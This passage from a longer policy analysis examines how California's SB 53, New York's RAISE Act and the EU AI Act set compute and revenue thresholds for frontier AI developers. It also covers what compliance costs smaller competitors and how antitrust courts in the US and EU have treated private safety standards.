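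The changes show that a public overseer can lose its independence from the industry even if the law that created it stays the same. The SEC chooses the PCAOB's members and approves its budget, so a new administration can change how strictly the board inspects auditors within a year or two. Smaller AI developers hoping for a federal supervisor's protection would depend on who held similar powers over that supervisor.

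## Whom the AI thresholds bind and what compliance costs

The exemption for small listed companies depended on one threshold, a public float of $75 million. The main American AI laws use two, for computing power and revenue, and a developer's duties depend on which it exceeds.

### The lines in California and New York

California's law applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. One H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour, though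 newer chips do the work for less.

A developer above this line has fairly light duties. It must publish a short report with each new model on matters such as the intended uses and any restrictions. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish employees who report them.

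The heavier duties apply to a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and justify any material change. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and report to the state, normally every three months, on the risks of models it uses internally. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Smaller developers also have duties, but they do not face this fine.

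The legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but added that such companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts let the attorney general change them directly. Under the final law, only the Legislature can, which makes the thresholds predictable for a growing company but slow to correct.

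New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same thresholds as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 was much harder on low-cost competitors. According to JD Supra, it defined a "large developer" as anyone who had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. It also covered distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

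New York's RAISE Act exempts academic research and charges large developers to fund the oversight. It also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Polk says the responsible office is in New York's Department of Financial Services. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in a journal version of the Wiley alert, add that this office can make rules. The office might therefore be able to write a private standard into the state's requirements without a new vote in the legislature, depending on how broadly it interprets its powers.

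Congress could override these rules, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In June 2026 two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In return it would require audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), but House Democrats rejected it within hours. A Senate draft from September would also override state laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Under either draft, how much relief smaller developers got would depend on the federal definitions.

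### Where an industry practice becomes law

In its analysis of SB 53, a California Assembly committee stressed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Private standards enter through the first item a large developer's framework must cover, which is how the developer approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

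This is weaker than a duty to adopt them. A developer could explain that it uses its own methods because it thinks the industry's are poor. But the law also requires it to follow the framework it publishes. Suppose SAFA issues a standard for testing models on biology, and a developer writes in its framework that it follows that standard. If it later skips a test the standard calls for, California's attorney general can sue, and the state would be enforcing a private rule because the developer had promised to follow it.

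A developer that never makes the promise does not break the law by ignoring SAFA. But it has to defend its choice in public, and a bank deciding between two suppliers may prefer the one that follows the common standard. The Legislature also left "industry-consensus" undefined. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could write a standard without Cohere, Meta or any open-weight developer and call it a consensus, and the law gives a court no test for whether it is one.

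Standards could also affect who is covered. When the Department of Technology advises on the definitions, it must consider whether they reflect "widely accepted national and international standards" and how other standards set similar thresholds. If a common standard used a threshold based on a model's abilities, the department would have a reason to recommend one too.

### The European line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. On the same assumptions, that much computing costs about $14 million. The presumption applies regardless of the developer's revenue. A developer can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

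When the negotiators agreed on this number in December 2023, probably only one or two models had crossed it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty. The count will keep growing unless somebody raises the threshold.

Developers above the threshold must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they sign the code of practice, which is one accepted way to comply. The code's safety chapter lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simplified ways and ask the EU's AI Office for help, but it does not exempt them. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is 3 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of €20 billion and 15 percent for one with €100 million. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small company is unlikely to pay the maximum, but its investors will know that the maximum exists.

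### Five developers

Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so every figure in this table except DeepSeek's is invented. New York's thresholds are the same as California's, so the results there should be similar.

| Developer | Training computation | Annual revenue | California | EU duties for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader | 10^27 | $20 billion | All duties | Yes |
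| A smaller developer with closed models | 5 × 10^25 | $300 million | None | Yes |
| An open-weight developer | 2 × 10^26 | $400 million | Short reports and incident reports | Yes |
| A company that adapts the open-weight model | 5 × 10^24 of its own | $1 billion | Probably none | No |
| DeepSeek, with its V3 model | 3 × 10^24 | Makes no difference | None | No |

California's law does not bind the company that adapts another's model, even though its product counts as a frontier model. The product counts because the original training run is part of the total, but the law binds only a person who has used enough computing power to cross the threshold, and this company has added just 2.5 percent. The company does not take on the original developer's duties in the EU either, because the Commission's guidelines transfer them only when a modification uses more than a third of the original computation.

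DeepSeek's figure comes from a rule of thumb that multiplies the number of parameters a model uses for each fragment of text by the number of fragments in its training data, then by six. The company reported 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments for V3, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. V3 dates from December 2024, and newer Chinese models may well have crossed a threshold. If so, their developers have the same duties as any others, though California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets there.

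So in California the burden falls almost entirely on companies that can afford it. Today's American safety laws barely apply to the leaders' smaller competitors, so it is hard to see how those laws protect the leaders. Such protection is more plausible in Europe, where the smaller developer in the table has the same basic duties as the leader.

Exclusion of competitors would also be more plausible if the threshold measured what a model can do. Efficient developers escape the present rules because they use little computation, but their models may still be very capable. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes DeepSeek's V3 as roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out about half a year earlier. Hassabis's plan and SAFA would both use benchmarks. That would be better for safety, since a model trained with little computation can be as dangerous as one trained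 with a lot, but it would cover companies that the compute threshold now exempts.

### Guarding the weights

The leading companies would gain most from a rule that developers could satisfy only by keeping control of their model weights. Neither California nor the EU has quite written such a rule. California requires a large developer's framework to cover the security of "unreleased model weights", so the duty ends when the developer publishes them. The security commitment in the European code also ends once the weights are available for download.

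The code's commitment on safeguards is a bigger problem for open-weight developers. Signatories must make their safeguards robust enough for the way they distribute the model, and the code gives fine-tuning as one example of an attack to withstand. A closed developer can watch for and stop attempts to retrain its model on harmful material. An open-weight developer has to show that its safeguards survive when strangers retrain the model on their own computers, which may be impossible for some dangers. The code doesn't forbid open models, but a regulator that applied this commitment strictly could have much the same effect.

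Security requirements also affect small companies with closed models. In 2024 the research organization RAND described five security levels, from one that stops amateurs to one that could withstand the most capable governments. RAND thought that nobody could yet reach the fifth level without help from the national security community. In its framework, Google DeepMind uses these levels to recommend how securely it should guard a model with a given ability. A leading company can redesign its own data centers to reach a higher level, but a smaller developer usually rents computers from a cloud provider, which may be Google, and depends on the security that provider offers.

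Two provisions soften this. The European code exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. The September 2025 version of Google's framework allowed lower security for a model whose abilities did not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Both provisions make sense, because nobody needs to steal a model when one at least as good is free. They also mean that strong open-weight models reduce costs for smaller developers of closed models. A government that restricted open models would unintentionally make more of those developers pay for high security.

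### Outside audits

Neither state law requires audits, the cost that critics of the leading companies mention most. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required them starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to another California Assembly analysis. The enacted law instead requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks. New York's final law also leaves out the audit requirement, MultiState reports.

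The European code goes further by requiring signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless they search early and find nobody suitable or can show that the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process. The second exception slightly favors established companies because a developer needs detailed knowledge of the comparison model, which is easiest to have when that model is its own. A newcomer has no previous model to use, although it may be able to use an open-weight one.

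Federal audits could help or hurt smaller developers. The House draft covered only the strongest laboratories, so their smaller competitors would have gained. If a later law required the same audits of every developer above a benchmark score, they would all need the few qualified auditors at once, and a startup would probably wait longest.

### Clauses that depend on what competitors do

OpenAI is not the only company that has reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found thirteen published frameworks in October 2025 and judged that at least six compared the company's risks with those of competitors' models. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and they differed a good deal:

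- Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then lobby the US government to act. (Anthropic has since replaced this version.)
- OpenAI would first have to conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer.
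- Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a competitor's release could keep its own model below the line.
- Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with tools that were already available, which could include a competitor's model.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept the provision on security levels.

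These clauses rest on the reasonable idea that if a dangerous ability is already available without safeguards, one more company's safeguards may protect nobody. Williams and colleagues explain why this idea can fail. A company would have to find out how capable the other model is, judge safeguards it cannot fully see, and then show that relaxing its own would not add to the total danger. Some risks also grow with the number of users, so the same relaxation can do more harm at a company with hundreds of millions of customers. One careless developer could also lead several others to lower their safeguards at once. They add that no airline would persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

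The effect on competition is harder to work out. If such a clause became part of a common standard, every developer could use it in principle, and a smaller one that trails the leaders might use it more often. But someone has to test the competitor's model first, and the leaders have the staff to do it. The clause also makes a strict standard less financially risky for a leader to propose, because the leader may drop the costly safeguards if a competitor ignores them. Whether a leader gains from raising rivals' costs depends on its own added cost, so even an option to avoid part of that cost makes the strategy more attractive.

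SB 53 only partly stops developers from using a competitor's release as an excuse. Under its definition of catastrophic risk, a developer can disregard information that the public could easily find elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model. But each company sets its own thresholds and safeguards, so it can write the excuse into its framework and comply with the law by following that framework.

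### A limit measured by perplexity

All the duties described so far let a developer build a stronger model if it takes precautions. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on the models themselves. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to move past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The suggested measure came from an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published on November 22.

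The measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model processes text as fragments called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. If a model always gave the correct token a 50 percent chance, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

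OpenAI measures its models' loss on private computer code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to stop at a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring what their models do.

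Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training and misses reinforcement learning, which comes second. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Kaplan also warned that limiting the first stage would push companies to do more of the second, which may be more dangerous.

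Other evidence supports this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

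The companies' scores are also hard to compare because each company tests on its own private code and splits text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss per token of 0.90. The one that splits it into 120 has a loss per token of 0.75, so it looks much closer to the limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) says that Anthropic would be in the second position because it uses more tokens per word. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to dislike a crude limit, but Anthropic's example of GPT-4o and o1 is still persuasive because both models are OpenAI's. Measuring the loss per character on a shared text would remove most of the distortion.

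A limit like this affects smaller developers in almost the opposite way to an audit requirement, because it stops the leaders first and gives everyone else time to catch up. It therefore raises the problem of collusion more than exclusion. The risk of exclusion comes later, with the conditions for moving past the limit. All developers can continue together if the condition is a monitoring milestone for the whole industry, but if each company must prove that its own monitoring is good enough, the leaders may get through while a competitor with ten safety researchers stays behind. Altman and Brockman did not say which condition they meant. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they also named no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty.

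### What compliance costs

Neither SB 53 nor the leading companies' frameworks give a total cost for testing, audits and security, and published figures cover only parts of that total. It is therefore unclear how much a smaller developer would pay.

The best figures on compliance costs concern filters. In January 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that a system for blocking dangerous conversations added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. About a year later they had a version that added roughly 1 percent. A common rule requiring such filters would have been a serious expense for a company with thin margins at the first figure, but would hardly matter at the second, provided that competitors can build the newer system too. A safeguard that seems too expensive when a rule is written may therefore cost much less two years later.

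Financial audits offer a rough comparison for the cost of outside AI audits. In 2006, the smallest listed companies paid 1.14 percent of revenue for them. At that rate, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $5.7 million. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because an AI audit is different work and fewer people can do it.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. The table compares a hypothetical compliance cost of $10 million a year with the cost of one training run and with annual revenue. The training costs in the second and third rows are calculated from the two compute thresholds at the chip prices used earlier. The other figures are hypothetical, except for California's revenue threshold.

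| Developer | Training run | Revenue | $10 million as share of training run | As share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $1 billion | $20 billion | 1% | 0.05% |
| At California's two lines | $140 million | $500 million | 7% | 2% |
| At the European compute line | $14 million | $50 million | 71% | 20% |

Thomas's argument that compliance is no real barrier, because a leading model costs billions anyway, holds in the first row and probably in the second. It fails in the third. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, and the additional training that turned it into the reasoning model R1 at $294,000. A duty costing $10 million would have been larger than both together. (These figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and the price of the chips, so the comparison exaggerates the burden.)

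But a developer in the third row may not have to spend as much on compliance as a leader. It has fewer models to test, and the European code allows it simpler methods. The argument about fixed costs depends mostly on whether compliance costs such a developer $10 million or $500,000, and only the developers and the firms that test for them can say which.

### Whether the market is concentrating anyway

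Even without safety rules, a few companies might come to control AI. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. Most of the cost is in training, so a second company that trains its own model seems to duplicate that expense. A company with more users also collects more data, which may help it build a better model and attract still more users.

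Goldstein and Salib disagree. They accept that only three or four companies compete to build the best model, but they think customers have many more to choose from. Each improvement at the top takes a disproportionate increase in computation, while better methods keep reducing the cost of reaching a given level of performance. A company that waits six months can therefore match the leader's old model for a fraction of the original cost. Goldstein and Salib expect this "fast-following" to continue indefinitely and keep prices low.

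Goldstein and Salib also think user data matters less than it did. Companies now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers. This takes engineers who can build good practice environments, and having many customers doesn't help much. If some companies did gain market power, Goldstein and Salib would want the government to do nothing for now, because the hope of temporary profits encourages innovation.

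Goldstein and Salib's argument about followers is the stronger one, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have done what it predicts. Their argument about data seems less secure, because a company that serves millions of customers learns which real tasks its agents fail at, and that may help it design better practice environments. They also set aside the markets for chips and cloud computing, where a company like Google may have advantages that a count of AI models does not show. Nor does a count of models measure market share. If most business customers pay one of three companies, ten cheaper models limit those companies' prices only if customers are willing to switch.

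Safety rules matter a great deal on Goldstein and Salib's account, because the competition they describe comes from companies that spend little. A standard that adds $10 million to the cost of every capable model would hardly affect the race between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it could make fast-following unprofitable for some low-price companies. But if Narechania and Sitaraman are right, many of those companies will disappear whatever the rules say, and it will be hard to show that a safety standard was to blame.

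## What courts have done about private safety standards

A developer that blames a safety standard for its losses can sue the companies that wrote it. American courts have heard such complaints for more than sixty years, and makers of gas burners, boiler parts and plastic tubing all won in the Supreme Court. Those plaintiffs complained of harm by private companies. Plaintiffs have been much less successful when a government adopted the standard, even if somebody lied to get it adopted.

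### Section 1 and the rule of reason

Most of these cases rest on section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 antitrust law. Section 1 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". That includes agreements to exclude a competitor as well as collusion, such as the slowdown agreement that chatbot subscribers alleged in September. A company that acts alone does not violate section 1. It can violate section 2, which prohibits monopolization, but that section is of little use against a company with several strong competitors.

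Courts read section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade, because a literal reading would ban almost every business contract. Even a bakery that promises all its bread to one shop restrains trade, since it cannot sell that bread to another. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing among competitors, without examining the effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, by deciding whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition.

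A rule-of-reason case now usually has three stages. First, the plaintiff must show that the agreement seriously harmed competition in a particular market, for example by raising prices or removing a product that customers wanted, and not just that the plaintiff lost sales. The defendants can then answer that the agreement also helps competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Courts usually judge standards this way because many standards help competition. For example, a buyer who cannot tell a safe boiler from a dangerous one may buy from an unknown manufacturer if its boiler has passed a common test.

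A private plaintiff that wins receives three times its losses. It can also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct.

### Why safety does not excuse an agreement not to compete

In 1972 the US government sued the National Society of Professional Engineers over a clause in its code of ethics. The clause barred the society's 69,000 members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work on bridges and buildings and endanger the public.

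The trial court did not investigate whether this was true, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that it did not have to. The justices called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and competitors could not decide otherwise for their own market. The justices also refused to make an exception for dangerous products, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people and the exception would have left little of the law in force.

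This is a problem for one of the main arguments for common AI standards, that competition pushes companies to release models before they are safe. Supporters can make that argument to Congress, but if leading AI companies used it in court to defend an agreement that suppressed competition, they would be repeating the engineers' defense.

The ruling does not rule out genuine safety standards. The engineers had stopped competing on price and argued that less competition was good for everyone, but they had not tested any bridges. A test of which AI models are safe is easier to defend, because it gives customers information they can use to choose.

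Under the rule of reason, courts judge a standard by its effect on competition, and it is unclear how much weight they could give to lives saved outside the market. Antitrust judges may therefore not be allowed to consider the best argument for an AI safety standard, which is that it could save such lives.

### The gas burner without a seal

The American Gas Association tested gas burners in its laboratories and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant Burners, an Illinois manufacturer, twice submitted a ceramic burner for heating houses and never got the seal. It sued the association and ten of its members, including six burner makers and two gas utilities. It alleged that the tests followed no objective standards, that its competitors influenced them, and that the utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal.

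The lower courts dismissed *Radiant Burners Inc v Peoples* because the public could still buy plenty of other burners. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1961. Nobody will buy a burner if they cannot get gas for it, and the justices held that a conspiracy to refuse to supply the gas would be illegal even if the victim was too small to matter to the economy.

The decision only allowed Radiant Burners to continue its lawsuit, so it does not show that the association did anything wrong. The Supreme Court also became more cautious about condemning boycotts automatically, and in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) it limited automatic condemnation mainly to groups that control something their competitors need and have no plausible efficiency reason for withholding it. A utility that refuses to connect an untested burner may well have a good reason. Still, courts scrutinize companies that jointly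 enforce a private standard more closely than companies that only agree on one.

### The volunteer who answered his own letter

A boiler can explode if it runs low on water, so a device called a fuel cutoff shuts off the fuel when the water drops too far. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the American market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 it lost an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, to a newcomer, Hydrolevel, whose cutoff included a time delay.

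John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the heating-boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The society's codes were advisory, but 46 states had adopted its boiler code. James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking the society whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. The society forwarded the letter to Hardin, who wrote a reply warning that with a delay the water might fall to a dangerous level. But a manufacturer can allow for the delay by placing the cutoff higher. A society employee signed the reply without checking it, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

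After Hydrolevel complained, the society conceded in 1972 that its code did not forbid time delays, but customers stayed wary. An internal investigation concluded that everyone at the society had behaved properly. James's part in the letter became public only when he testified before a Senate subcommittee in 1975. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold everything, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

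The society argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. In *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the Supreme Court held it liable anyway, because the society's reputation had made the letter damaging. The majority reasoned that allowing ignorance as a defense would encourage standards bodies to supervise their volunteers as little as possible.

Justice Lewis Powell objected that the society answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the whole organization to crippling damages. The majority limited its ruling by noting that the case did not involve "a good-faith interpretation" with reasonable support in health or safety, so a committee that gives an honest but debatable answer may not be liable.

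### Lower damages for the body, but not for its members

Congress partly addressed Powell's concern in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Under the act, a standards body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of its work in time owes a successful plaintiff only the plaintiff's actual losses, not three times as much. Courts must also judge its standards work under the rule of reason rather than condemn it automatically.

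Companies that take part get no such relief if they stand to benefit directly from the standard. If a court found that a standard illegally cost a developer $10 million, the standards body would owe at most $10 million, but the companies that rigged the standard could owe $30 million. This division is sensible because a nonprofit body may have little money, and the companies are more tempted to rig the standard.

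To qualify, a body must write voluntary standards by consensus, through open procedures that balance different interests and allow appeals. SAFA would probably not qualify if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept control of it. The act therefore gives the companies a modest reason to let others in, although they would still face triple damages themselves.

### The freedom to lobby for a harmful law

Companies have much more freedom when they petition the government. In the 1950s a group of railroads ran a partly deceptive publicity campaign for laws against heavy trucks. The truckers sued, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Noerr* (1961). The justices reasoned that the Sherman Act regulates business and not politics, that people must be free to ask for laws, and that a government needs to hear what they want. Petitioning immunity is also called Noerr-Pennington immunity, partly after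 this case.

The immunity covers the harm a law does to competitors and harm incidental to the campaign, such as the loss of customers who believed the railroads. A company loses the immunity if its petition is a sham, meaning that the company does not really want the government to act.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore jointly lobby Congress for a safety law that would ruin their competitors, even if they exaggerate the dangers. Courts found it harder to decide whether companies have the same freedom inside a private standards body whose rules legislatures routinely copy.

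### 394 votes to 390

The National Fire Protection Association is a private body that had more than 31,500 members in the 1980s. Many states and cities adopted its National Electrical Code almost unchanged. The code allowed steel but not plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires inside walls. In 1980 Indian Head, which had begun selling plastic conduit, proposed that the code allow it. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then went to the association's annual meeting, where a simple majority would decide.

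Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, met with other steel companies to plan a defense. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and paid more than $100,000 for the recruits' fees and expenses. Allied alone brought 155, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against plastic at the meeting, but the proposal lost by 394 to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because it found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them.

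There was some scientific basis for worrying about plastic, which might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The jury found that Allied had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. It still held the company liable, because Allied had subverted the association's procedure, harmed competition and not used the least restrictive way of opposing plastic. It awarded $3.8 million before tripling. (The association later allowed plastic in low buildings and then in all of them.)

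Allied claimed petitioning immunity because it had wanted to influence the governments that copied the code. The Supreme Court rejected this by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), because the association had no official authority and some of the people who voted stood to profit from the result. Allied could have lobbied legislatures or argued its case before a neutral committee, but it could not claim a lobbyist's protection after filling the committee with people who shared its interest. Obeying the association's rules did not help Allied either, because following rules that fail to prevent bias does not make the result lawful.

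The ruling covers only companies that have a financial interest in a standard and help to set it, and only the harm the standard does "of its own force in the marketplace", for instance when a builder avoids a product that lacks approval. The jury had awarded nothing for harm from governments adopting the code. The justices did not review whether packing the vote violated the Sherman Act, and they called the immunity question "close to the line". Calkins observed in *Developments in Antitrust and the First Amendment* (1988) that the decision created new uncertainties but offered some hope of resolving old ones.

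### The false warning about storage tanks

A later case showed how much the source of the harm matters. Sessions Tank Liners repaired leaking underground tanks by coating the inside with epoxy, which usually cost owners less than replacing them. Joor Manufacturing sold new steel tanks. Its president, Howard Robbins, volunteered for a subcommittee of the Western Fire Chiefs Association, whose model fire code many towns adopted as law.

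Robbins told the subcommittee that lining was unsafe and would void a tank's safety certification, which could make the association liable. After Sessions's representatives had presented and left, he proposed that the code require owners to remove leaking tanks. The subcommittee agreed unanimously, and the fire chiefs later approved the change. Robbins also wrote to fire officials about it. Many stopped issuing permits for lining, and Sessions's business declined sharply.

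The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held Joor liable in 1991 because Robbins had knowingly made false statements, and it found that fire officials had relied on them. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that judgment by two votes to one (*Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Manufacturing, Inc.*). The court did not dispute that Robbins had lied, but Sessions had proved only losses from officials refusing permits. It had not shown that any customer in a place where lining was still legal had turned it down because of the code.

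The majority worried that judges would otherwise have to examine each government's decision to find out what had caused it. It also noted that officials, unlike private companies, answer to the public. This argument is reasonable when a legislature holds hearings and weighs the evidence. It is less convincing when a small town copies a technical code because it cannot afford to write one, since whoever misleads the private committee has then in effect made the town's law.

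Other courts may be less forgiving. In Amphastar, the First Circuit refused to let a later patent lawsuit excuse the alleged deception of a private standards body. But a company that persuades a private body to exclude a competitor is still better protected from antitrust liability once a government makes the exclusion mandatory.

### Cranes and cement in Europe

The European Union's main rule on anticompetitive agreements, Article 101 of its treaty, also covers decisions by trade associations. It permits a restriction if consumers get a fair share of the benefits and the restriction is necessary to achieve them. Two cases show how it applies to standards.

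SCK, a Dutch foundation, certified crane-hire companies. These companies often hired extra cranes from one another, but SCK barred those it certified from hiring cranes from any company it had not certified. Excluded companies complained to the European Commission. In 1995 the Commission fined SCK and FNK, a closely linked trade association that had also recommended prices. The EU's Court of First Instance largely upheld the decision in *SCK and FNK v Commission* (1997). The court accepted that a certification scheme might sometimes justify such a ban, but only if the scheme was open to everyone and recognized equivalent guarantees from other systems, and it found that SCK's scheme met neither condition.

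EMC Development, a Swedish company with a new kind of cement, complained to the Commission that established producers had used the European cement standard to keep its product out of the market. The Commission rejected the complaint because the standard was not binding and had been set through an open and transparent procedure. The General Court upheld that decision in *EMC Development v Commission* (2010). Unlike the crane companies, EMC could not point to a rule that stopped customers from dealing with it.

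The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are consistent with both cases. A standardization agreement will normally be lawful if it meets four conditions:

- Anyone in the affected market can take part in writing the standard.
- The procedure is transparent.
- Nobody has to comply with the standard.
- Access to the standard is available on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms.

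An agreement that fails one of these conditions may still be lawful, but the Commission will look at its actual effects. The guidelines allow some limits on participation, for instance if the limits are temporary and competitors can comment at the main stages. They are much stricter about an association that sets a standard and presses others not to sell products that don't meet it.

American companies have less guidance. In 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which Felstead quotes.

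### An AI standard that nobody has to follow

Suppose SAFA publishes a standard requiring developers to monitor their users, which a small open-weight developer cannot do. The developer removes dangerous knowledge from its models instead, but SAFA refuses to certify them. The developer's chances in court depend mostly on how the standard takes effect.

If the standard is purely voluntary, the company will probably lose. It can show easily enough that competitors agreed on the text, but it must also show that the agreement harmed competition in some market, for example that hospitals now pay more because a useful open model has disappeared. As long as hospitals are free to buy the model, SAFA can answer that it has only published an opinion.

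Courts have been sympathetic to that answer. In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), eye surgeons sued their professional association because it had called an operation for nearsightedness experimental. They lost because the association had not stopped anyone from performing the operation or paying for it. *EMC Development* suggests that European law would probably lead to the same result if SAFA's procedure was open. If three companies wrote the standard alone, the developer could at least get the Commission to look at the standard's effects.

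So neither legal system offers much help against a standard that works through reputation. If a thousand banks independently insist on SAFA's certificate, the developer could lose most of its market without any illegal agreement.

### An AI standard that cloud providers require

If the large cloud companies refused to offer any model without SAFA's certificate, the situation would be close to *Radiant Burners*, with computing in place of gas. A developer suing in the United States would have its strongest case here, but it would still have to prove that the cloud companies agreed with each other, or with SAFA, to refuse uncertified models. A SAFA rule requiring members to refuse them would be enough. Without such a rule, the developer would have to find evidence of an agreement in emails or minutes, or show that the refusals make sense only as part of a shared plan.

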